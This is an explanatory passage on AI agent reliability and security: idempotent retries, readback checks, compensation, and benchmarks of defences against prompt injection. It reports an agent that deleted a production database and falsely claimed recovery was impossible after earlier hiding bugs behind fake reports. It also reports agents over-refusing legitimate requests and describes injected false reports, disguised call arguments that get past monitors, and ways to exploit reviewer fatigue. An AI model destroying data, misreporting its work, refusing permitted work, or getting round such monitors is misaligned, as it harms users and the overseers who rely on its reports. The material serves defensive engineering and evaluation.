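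The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Nolan instead describes him as recovering the data manually, but in both accounts the agent was wrong that the data couldn't be recovered.

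Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. A readback doesn't need to determine which. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. If he had believed it, he might have abandoned data that still existed.

Most of this account comes from one user's posts, so it can't show how common such errors are. It does show why a company should independently check an agent's reports of failure as well as its reports of success. According to The Register, Lemkin had complained the day before that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, so a recovery report written by the agent would also have been poor evidence. Software with read-only access to Replit's backup system could have listed the available versions of the database. A listed version can still be damaged, so the final check would be to restore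 it to a separate database and compare its records with those the company expected.

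## Retrying, avoiding duplicates and undoing effects

The host sends the $40 refund for order 4817, and the connection times out. As the readback example showed, a timeout alone doesn't reveal whether the payment system made the refund. The request may also still be waiting in a queue and take effect later. What the customer ends up with depends on what the host does next:

| Host's next step | Request never arrived | Refund made, reply lost | Request still on its way |
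|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Send a new request | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Resend with the original idempotency key | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The table follows the scheme that Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, use to score agents' choices after a timeout.

Resending a request until a reply arrives gets it through, but possibly several times. This is called at-least-once delivery. Under at-most-once delivery, the request is never resent, which may leave the customer unpaid. Many software libraries resend automatically. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated this with six services and injected faults. With automatic resending, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agent never learned that the first attempt had timed out, so it couldn't check whether the action had already happened.

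### Idempotency keys

With an idempotency key, the host can resend safely without knowing what happened. The payment system handles a request with a key like this:

1. It looks up the key in its records.
2. If the key is new, it stores the key with the request's details, makes the refund and stores the result.
3. If it already has the key, it returns the stored result and makes no second refund.

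Every copy of the request carries the same key, so the payment system carries out at most one of them. Resending until a reply arrives ensures that it carries out one. The system must recognise the key even while it is still processing the original request.

In Wang's experiments, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced the rate of duplicate effects after a lost reply by 56.9 percentage points. When the safety tests were repeated on a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the protected ones produced none.

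Real services limit the protection that idempotency keys give. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed. It can also delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and after that the same key produces a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes, so a host that resends after an hour's outage could repeat the action. Some PayPal interfaces don't accept keys at all. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a common format for sending keys over the web, but that version of the draft expired in April 2026.

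### Verify before retry

Another approach is to look for the effect before resending. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine this with a key in a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. In simplified notation, their algorithm is:

```
 1  send(call, key)
 2  repeat up to N times:
 3      reply = wait_for_reply()
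 4      if reply is success:           return success
 5      if reply is definite failure:  return failure
 6      pause, longer each time
 7      found = readback()
 8      if found is true:              return success
 9      if found is unknown:           start the next round
10      if found is false:             send(call, key)
11  return failure
```

Lines 4 and 5 accept any clear reply. After a timeout, line 6 gives slow records time to update, and line 7 checks the postcondition. If the refund exists, line 8 stops without resending. If the answer is unknown, line 9 tries again. If the refund is absent, line 10 resends the call with the same key. Line 11 gives up after the last round.

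The researchers tested the wrapper on two tasks with simulated tools and one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial effects and conflicts. The probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs:

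| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

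At the high fault level, the drop in duplicates is statistically significant (p = 0.0005 for the customer task and 0.0002 for the invoice task). The paper describes the drop as significant in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The baseline was also easy to beat because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

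At the high fault level, all 25 runs of the customer task with the wrapper counted as successes, even though five contained a duplicate. The formal definition of success covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so a run with two welcome messages could still pass.

In a separate experiment on the customer task at the medium fault level, the researchers tested checking without retrying:

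| Method | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is absent | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking alone did better than the full method. The researchers say this is because each retry creates another chance of a duplicate or a new fault. If this experiment used 25 runs per method, as the main one did, the 8-point difference is only two runs, so it could also be chance. Success and duplicates add up to 100% in every row, which suggests that this experiment counted success differently from the main one. A company that never retried refunds would also need another way to pay customers whose first request really failed.

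Li retested the idea with newer models and a wrapper that checked before resending but didn't add keys. Strong models already checked before retrying, and Claude Opus 5.5's exactly-once success rate was 77% with or without the wrapper. The weakest of the four models improved only from 59% to 62%.

### Faults in the published algorithm

Line 4 accepts a reported success without a readback. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that a service can report success after applying only part of a change, but their algorithm checks the result only when the reply is unclear, so it accepts a partial change that is reported as a success.

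Line 11 can report a failure that didn't happen. The experiments allowed one retry. If N is 1, the algorithm as printed resends the refund on line 10, leaves the loop without waiting for the reply, and returns "failure" even if the resent request worked. An unknown readback also ends as "failure". The agent may then propose the refund again, and the method for building keys makes that dangerous:

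`key = hash(agent, action, arguments, time bucket)`

A time bucket is a fixed interval, such as a particular minute. Suppose buckets last 60 seconds and the agent proposes the same refund at 59 and 61 seconds:

| Call | Time | Bucket, ⌊t / 60⌋ | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 s | 0 | `hash(support-agent, refund, 4817/4000/card_8841, 0)` |
| Repeated | 61 s | 1 | `hash(support-agent, refund, 4817/4000/card_8841, 1)` |

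The payment system receives two different keys and pays twice. Line 10 is safe because it reuses the key from line 1, but a duplicate payment can still occur if the agent makes a new call or the host restarts and recomputes the key. If calls start at random times and each bucket lasts w seconds, a repeat d seconds later falls in a new bucket with probability d/w, or always if d is at least w. With one-minute buckets, a repeat after 30 seconds has a 50% chance of falling in a new bucket.

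Longer buckets cause the opposite error. If the company owes a customer two separate $10 credits on the same order, both calls may get the same key, and the payment system will ignore the second one.

### When the request is still on its way

Checking first also fails if the original request takes effect after the check. Li proves that no amount of care fixes this without a key or a known limit on the delay. Suppose a method always completes the refund within time T when the original request never arrived. To do that, it must resend by time T. Now suppose the original request is merely slow and takes effect after a delay

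`δ > T + λ`

where λ is the time the records take to show a change. Until the method resends, everything it can observe is the same in both cases, so it resends here too and the customer gets $80.

In Li's tests, six frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the reply to a completed request timed out, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. That fault produces no error message, so the request has to carry an idempotency key from the start.

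Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave only 84%, compared with 94% when every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically.

A check can do harm by giving false reassurance. Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check (13%) than when they did (28% to 31%), because without a check they usually asked a simulated human operator. That operator always knew the truth, though a real one might not.

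### A key that the host sets once

Models usually use keys correctly when a tool accepts them. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. No duplicate occurred in the 432 cases where an agent resent a delayed request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`.

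Liu and colleagues found that wording alone can cause such a mistake. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks. A host that manages the keys itself removes the risk, and Li likewise recommends assigning one fixed key to each intended action and overriding any key the model supplies.

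A corrected procedure for the refund has six steps:

1. **Create a record.** When the policy approves the refund, the host stores the approved call, its postcondition and a random key in its database. It reserves the $40 in the same transaction.
2. **Send.** The host marks the record as "sent", then sends the call with the key.
3. **Read back after every reply, including a success.** If the postcondition is true, the host marks the refund as done. If the readback finds a wrong or extra refund, the host stops and calls for a correction.
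4. **Resend with the same key** if the refund hasn't appeared and the payment system still remembers the key. The host pauses longer each time and limits the number of attempts.
5. **Stop when the key no longer protects the request.** The host may then resend only if the payment system confirms that the original request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. Otherwise the record stays "unknown", the $40 stays reserved, and a person investigates.
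6. **Recognise repeats.** If the agent proposes the refund again for the same task, the host returns the existing record's status. A separate refund needs its own approval, which creates a new record and key.

If the host crashes, it finds the key in the database when it restarts and continues from step 3. Step 3 can't rely on the agent's report, because agents in Li's tests reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. Step 5 uses Liu and colleagues' rule for retries without a key, and an empty search result doesn't satisfy that rule.

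### Rollback and compensation

Suppose the readback finds that the customer received two $40 refunds. The remedy depends on which systems have changed.

Rollback restores the earlier state as if nothing had happened. A database can do this for changes inside an unfinished transaction. If the host crashes while creating the refund record and reserving the $40, the database discards both. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's files. It runs commands on a temporary copy, then either moves the changes to the real folder or discards them.

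The host can't roll back a payment company's records, so it can only compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one. A saga organises compensation across several systems. As *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) explains, the developer pairs each step with a compensating step, and if a later step fails, a coordinator runs the compensating steps for everything that succeeded. In that paper's system, a failed step needs no compensation because it changed nothing. But a tool call that timed out may have changed something, so the coordinator has to read back the result before deciding whether to compensate.

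Compensating for an action doesn't fully erase it. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee, and someone else may already have seen the booking. To correct the second $40 refund, the company would have to charge the customer $40, and that charge could fail or need her consent. The charge is also a new effect that can time out, so it needs its own policy check, key and readback.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that decides when an agent's effects become final. It treats each according to whether the company can undo or delay it:

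| Effect | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Happens immediately | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | Waits | Atomix discards it |

If an agent books a hotel and a car but the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and never sends the confirmation email.

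Atomix also handles agents that work on the same records, such as one cancelling an order while another changes its address. Each group of actions T gets a position e(T) in a sequence. Atomix makes T final only when

`frontier(r) ≥ e(T)` for every record r that T read or changed

where the frontier shows how far the coordinating software has confirmed that earlier work on r is complete. In tests with four agents competing for the same orders, Atomix produced no conflicting changes in 100 runs, whereas locking a record only during each call allowed almost five per run.

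On customer service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault per call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work finished 16, so the experiment shows no advantage over that method. None of the other methods finished more than 7% of tasks.

### Effects that can only be held back

An email can't be unsent, so the only control is to stage it, which means preparing it but holding it until the rest of the task has passed its checks. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task failed, timed out or was cancelled. Atomix sent none of them, saga compensation sent 400 and checkpoint replay sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for the email tool. Every method delivered all 500 legitimate emails.

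When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Staging therefore depends on someone labelling each tool correctly and on every call going through Atomix.

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together with the steps that led to them. This lets it catch a message derived from secret data, much as the confidentiality labels do. Cordon stopped all 45 harmful test workflows before any harm became permanent, compared with 14 for rules modelled on existing defences. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the rules, so the result is weak evidence about how Cordon compares with real products. If Cordon crashes after releasing an action, it resends the action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

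An agent can't use the result of a staged action until the action happens, so it can't hold a flight booking and also put the booking number in an itinerary. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the action in the meantime. Atomix releases held actions one at a time, so the first may succeed and the second fail.

For order 4817, the host should therefore release the refund, wait until the readback is true, and only then release the email telling the customer that she has her money.

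## How much these controls stop, and at what cost

Results from different papers are hard to compare, because most papers test one design on their own tasks and with their own definition of a successful attack. Aljumaily and colleagues tested prompt defences, fixed rules, human approval and taint tracking on the same 13 tasks with the same judge. Their agent has 12 simulated tools. Five read data, such as emails and web pages, and an attacker can plant text in what they return. The other seven take actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing a setpoint (the target value for a piece of industrial equipment).

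The judge is a program that puts the arguments of each executed call into canonical form, then compares the call with what the user's request authorises. It does this without using the defence under test. If a model makes the call an attacker wants but a monitor blocks it, the attack counts as failed.

### Four monitors and 33 disguised calls

The researchers wrote four monitors and gave each of them 33 variants of harmful calls, with no model involved:

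| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the tool is permitted | 27 (82%) |
| Naive argument checks | The arguments, with simple tests | 18 (55%) |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with tests that allow for disguised values | 6 (18%) |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this call, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 (3%) |

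One variant disguises the harmful value by adding the attacker to a list of legitimate recipients, and another by attaching a second command to a permitted shell command.

Testing a policy with ordinary attacks may not reveal that its argument checks are weak. In simulation, attackers who didn't vary the arguments did equally well against naive and hardened checks. An attacker who varied them and tried up to 25 times got past the naive checks on 85% of tasks and the hardened ones on 31%.

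The strictest monitor's result follows partly from the test's design. The monitor's list of permitted calls is the same as the judge's list of authorised calls, so their decisions about which calls to allow could hardly differ. The result shows what a complete and correct policy can achieve, but it doesn't measure how often companies write one.

### Two small models under attack

The researchers then ran the tasks with two open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each combination of model and defence had 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones. "Marking" means labelling untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and the detector is the same model prompted to spot injections.

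| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
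| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, marking and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The task-bound monitor blocked nearly all the calls that attackers tricked the models into proposing, but it did not make the models harder to trick. With the monitor in place, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded, respectively.

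All 14 successes came from one task, in which the agent has to report a pressure reading and the planted text makes it write a false report. The agent uses the correct tool and file for its assigned task, so only the report's content is wrong. If the episodes were spread evenly, each task had 12, and the larger model wrote the false report in all 12. The judge checks for the attacker's exact phrase, so it may have missed some paraphrased false reports. At the support desk, the equivalent would be a false note on order 4817.

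On the larger model, marking combined with a detector did better than the monitor. It stopped all 156 attacks, including the false report, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. With this many episodes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2%. With the same defence on the smaller model, 10% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 37% of ordinary tasks.

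The attacks in these runs were fixed in advance, and prompt-based defences that do well against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them. In their simulation, the researchers assumed that repeated attempts would eventually always get past such defences. This was too pessimistic, because the larger model's detector held through every attempt in the real runs. Combining the detector with the monitor gave the best security on both models, but it reduced the number of tasks the smaller model completed.

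The task-bound monitor also protected against the smaller model's own mistakes. Without a defence, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of episodes with no attacker. The monitor blocked all of these calls, and task completion rose from 50% to 71%. The larger model made no unauthorised calls in these episodes.

These are small models, and 13 tasks cover little of what agents do. About 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes ended in output that the software couldn't read, which may have hidden some attacks.

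### Whether better rules would remove the remainder

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that rules can't identify some harmful actions. Adding hand-written rules for cloud systems raised accuracy on unfamiliar actions from 48% to 56%, but accuracy didn't change in three categories where harmful and harmless actions look alike. For example, a command that sends data to a web address may be routine monitoring or theft. Language-model judges classified about 84% of the same actions correctly.

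Yang's rules look for patterns in the command itself, and the conclusion is convincing for rules of that kind. A rule tied to the task can also compare the destination with the addresses the task requires, which would distinguish many cases of monitoring from theft. The false pressure report would still pass, because catching it requires a person or another model to compare its content with the actual reading.

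### Results on newer models

Newer models still break rules stated in their prompts. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on simulated business tools with policies such as a cap on transfer size. The attacks were the user's own requests, which asked for a forbidden action through a permitted tool. Without the policy, the model carried out over 98% of these requests. With the policy in its prompt, it still broke the rules in 13% to 15% of episodes, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

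Shang and colleagues trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to check calls against the policy. It reduced violations to about 8% but wrongly blocked 6% to 7% of legitimate requests. The researchers kept only test cases that an executable rule checker could decide, so fixed rules could have covered all of them, but they didn't test complete rules as a defence.

*AIRGuard* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing one policy in two ways. Putting the policy in the prompt lowered attack success from 22% to 17%. Enforcing it in software on each call lowered attack success to 4%, but also lowered the utility score from 86% to 75%.

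Prompts can achieve much more than that. *LITMUS* (2026) judges attacks by their effects in a real operating system. One short instruction told the agent to state each action's effect before taking it, and to refuse if the effect or the request was harmful. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 71.5% to 18.2% with DeepSeek-v3.2. Because a prompt's effect varies with the model and the type of attack, a company has to measure that effect again whenever it changes the model.

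Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with models as recent as Claude Opus 5, but their security tests assume the agent is already hijacked, so they don't measure how well a model itself resists hijacking.

### Judging effects instead of answers

Some benchmarks measure whether the model agreed to the attack in its answer. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared that method with checking what the agent did. They wrote 600 adversarial tasks and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one set of runs, another model judged the text of the answer. In a second set, the agent had working tools in a sandbox, and software checked the files, emails, databases and other stored data for harm.

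The researchers repeated both sets with four prompt policies, giving 3,000 runs of each kind per policy:

| Prompt policy | Answers that accepted the attack | Sandbox runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 124 (4.1%) |
| Short reminder before and after the user's content | 14.8% | 76 (2.5%) |
| Layered rules | 9.1% | 76 (2.5%) |
| Long, detailed rules | 9.2% | 71 (2.4%) |

The layered rules reduced the attacks that models accepted in their answers by two thirds, but reduced harmful effects by about 40%, no more than the short reminder did. Models also rank differently on the two measures. Without a policy, Qwen3.6-Plus accepted more attacks in text than GLM-5.1 (35.5% against 27.5%) but did harm less often (1.7% against 5.0%).

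Sandbox runs caused harm in 2.9% of cases where the matching text answer had passed the check and 3.1% of cases where it had failed. About 85% of all answers passed, and 291 of the 347 runs with harm matched an answer that had passed, which is roughly the number to expect if the check carried no information. The text answers and the harm came from separate runs with different prompts, so the judge may have read each answer correctly while the model behaved differently once it had tools. Either way, a company can't rely on a model's answers in a text-only test to predict what the agent will do.

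The amount of harm depended more on the model than on the prompt. Without a policy, Claude Opus 4.7 did harm in 3 of 600 sandbox runs and Kimi K2.5 in 68. Tian and colleagues tested no control outside the model, so their study doesn't measure how much more harm a monitor would have prevented.

### Why the success rate hides severity

An attack success rate counts a false note and a stolen $400 as one success each. Aljumaily and colleagues also score each type of call from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, running a shell command 8, and sending out confidential data 10. For N episodes, they take the worst unauthorised call in each one and average the scores:

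`harm = (1/N) × Σ (highest severity executed in episode i)`

The following figures come from a simulation in which an attacker fully controls the model and tries every available attack. An action is severe if it scores 8 or more.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Severe action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Tool list | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
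| Task-bound permissions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

Going from a tool list to hardened argument checks lowers the success rate by only a third, but it prevents most of the severe actions. A company that looked only at the success rate would underestimate the improvement.

The severity score has its own weakness because it depends on the tool and ignores the content. Three successes of severity 3 over 13 tasks would give the harm figure of 0.69 (3 × 3 / 13). A false report about pressure in an industrial plant scores 3, like any other unauthorised file write, even if it leads an engineer to leave a valve closed. Scoring those three successes at 9 would raise the harm to 2.08. A company that uses this measure should base the scores on its own possible losses.

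### Missing rules and tired reviewers

Aljumaily and colleagues tested incomplete policies and human approval only in simulation. They removed rules at random from the task-bound monitor and measured the harm from a compromised model:

| Share of rules present | Harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

In this simulation, the harm is the same with no rules as with no defence, so a missing rule evidently lets a call through. Under default deny, a missing permission would block the call instead, and the company would be left with unfinished tasks.

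The simulated reviewer becomes less careful as requests accumulate. If L is the average number of requests per ordinary task and k the number of earlier attempts and requests, the chance of catching a harmful call is

`h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k`

With 0.6 requests per task, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful calls at first but 36% after ten requests. An attacker who controls the model can exploit this by asking repeatedly. With a reviewer and taint tracking but no monitor, the attacker carried out a severe action in every simulated episode. Removing the effects of fatigue and repetition only lowered this to 93% of episodes, because small chances of a mistake add up over repeated requests, whether a person or a judge model reviews them.

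An approval budget limits the number of requests per task, after which software denies the rest automatically. These are the results without a monitor:

| Requests allowed per task | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The budget helps a lot, but 17% is still far worse than the task-bound monitor's zero. With that monitor in place, asking a person to approve severe calls made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful one. Asking for approval of less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the harm from 0.69 to 0.26, because the reviewer could catch some of the false content that the rules permitted.

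No real person reviewed anything in these tests. The formula's numbers are assumptions, and they largely determine the percentages.

### The cost in finished work, delay and attention

Enforcing rules can raise or lower the number of tasks an agent completes. Completions rose with Aljumaily and colleagues' smaller model and in the airline experiment with gpt-4o-mini, because the rules stopped the agents' own mistakes. Completions fell in Sigdel and Baral's replayed workflows. Their strictest rules, which added approval of risky calls to the argument rules and call limits, reduced completions further, to 3 of 45 runs. These rules blocked 68% of the injected misuse, compared with 60% without the approval requirement, a difference that could be due to chance.

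*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at the policy writer did no better. But task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Banking tasks were unaffected, while completion of Slack tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The loss shows how many tasks poorly fitted rules can prevent an agent from completing, and a stronger policy writer might have reduced it. The researchers work for a company that sells agent security, and they used only eight tasks from each setting.

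Wrongful blocks can outnumber prevented violations, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests broke the policy, an agent with Claude Sonnet 5's error rates in Shang and colleagues' tests would stop about 86 of the 100 violations and refuse about 880 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Filters on what tools return have the same problem. Sigdel and Baral's detector for leaked secrets caught 87.5% of the secrets they planted, but about five in six of its alarms were false.

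Delay depends mostly on whether a check calls a language model. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because it used a model to write and update its policies. In Sigdel and Baral's simulation, which used no model, the 95th-percentile delay fell from 14.7 to 7.0 milliseconds under the strictest rules. This drop doesn't show that useful work got faster, because blocked calls never ran and the limits cut off repeated attempts.

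The studies provide the least evidence on human workload. Sigdel and Baral's strictest rules produced only one approval request in 45 runs, and a simulated reviewer answered it. With Aljumaily and colleagues' monitor, asking for approval in tainted sessions produced 0.57 requests per ordinary task, or 570 a day for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks daily. Their simulation assumes that 40% of ordinary tasks involve untrusted text. An AI customer support agent reads a customer's email in nearly every task, so its reviewers could expect more requests.

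### Testing the controls together

No published study appears to have tested policy, host, broker and readback together, though some designs combine several of them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a running system that has a policy check, a separate credential for each agent and a signed record of decisions. *Proof of Execution* (2026) checks whether each step was authorised and whether lasting changes match permitted actions. Wu and colleagues describe ToolGate, which tests a postcondition before it accepts a tool's result as true.

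Multiplying the results of separate studies can't fill this gap, because the controls can all fail on the same action. The false pressure report, for example, would pass all four. The policy permits the report, the host sends it unchanged, and the broker's credential covers the right file. The readback finds exactly the approved text in that file and returns true.

A useful experiment would give an agent the same tasks, attacks and faults with all four controls in place, then remove one control at a time. The faults would need to include lost replies and false success messages, as in the retry studies, because attacks alone would produce almost no errors for the readback to detect.
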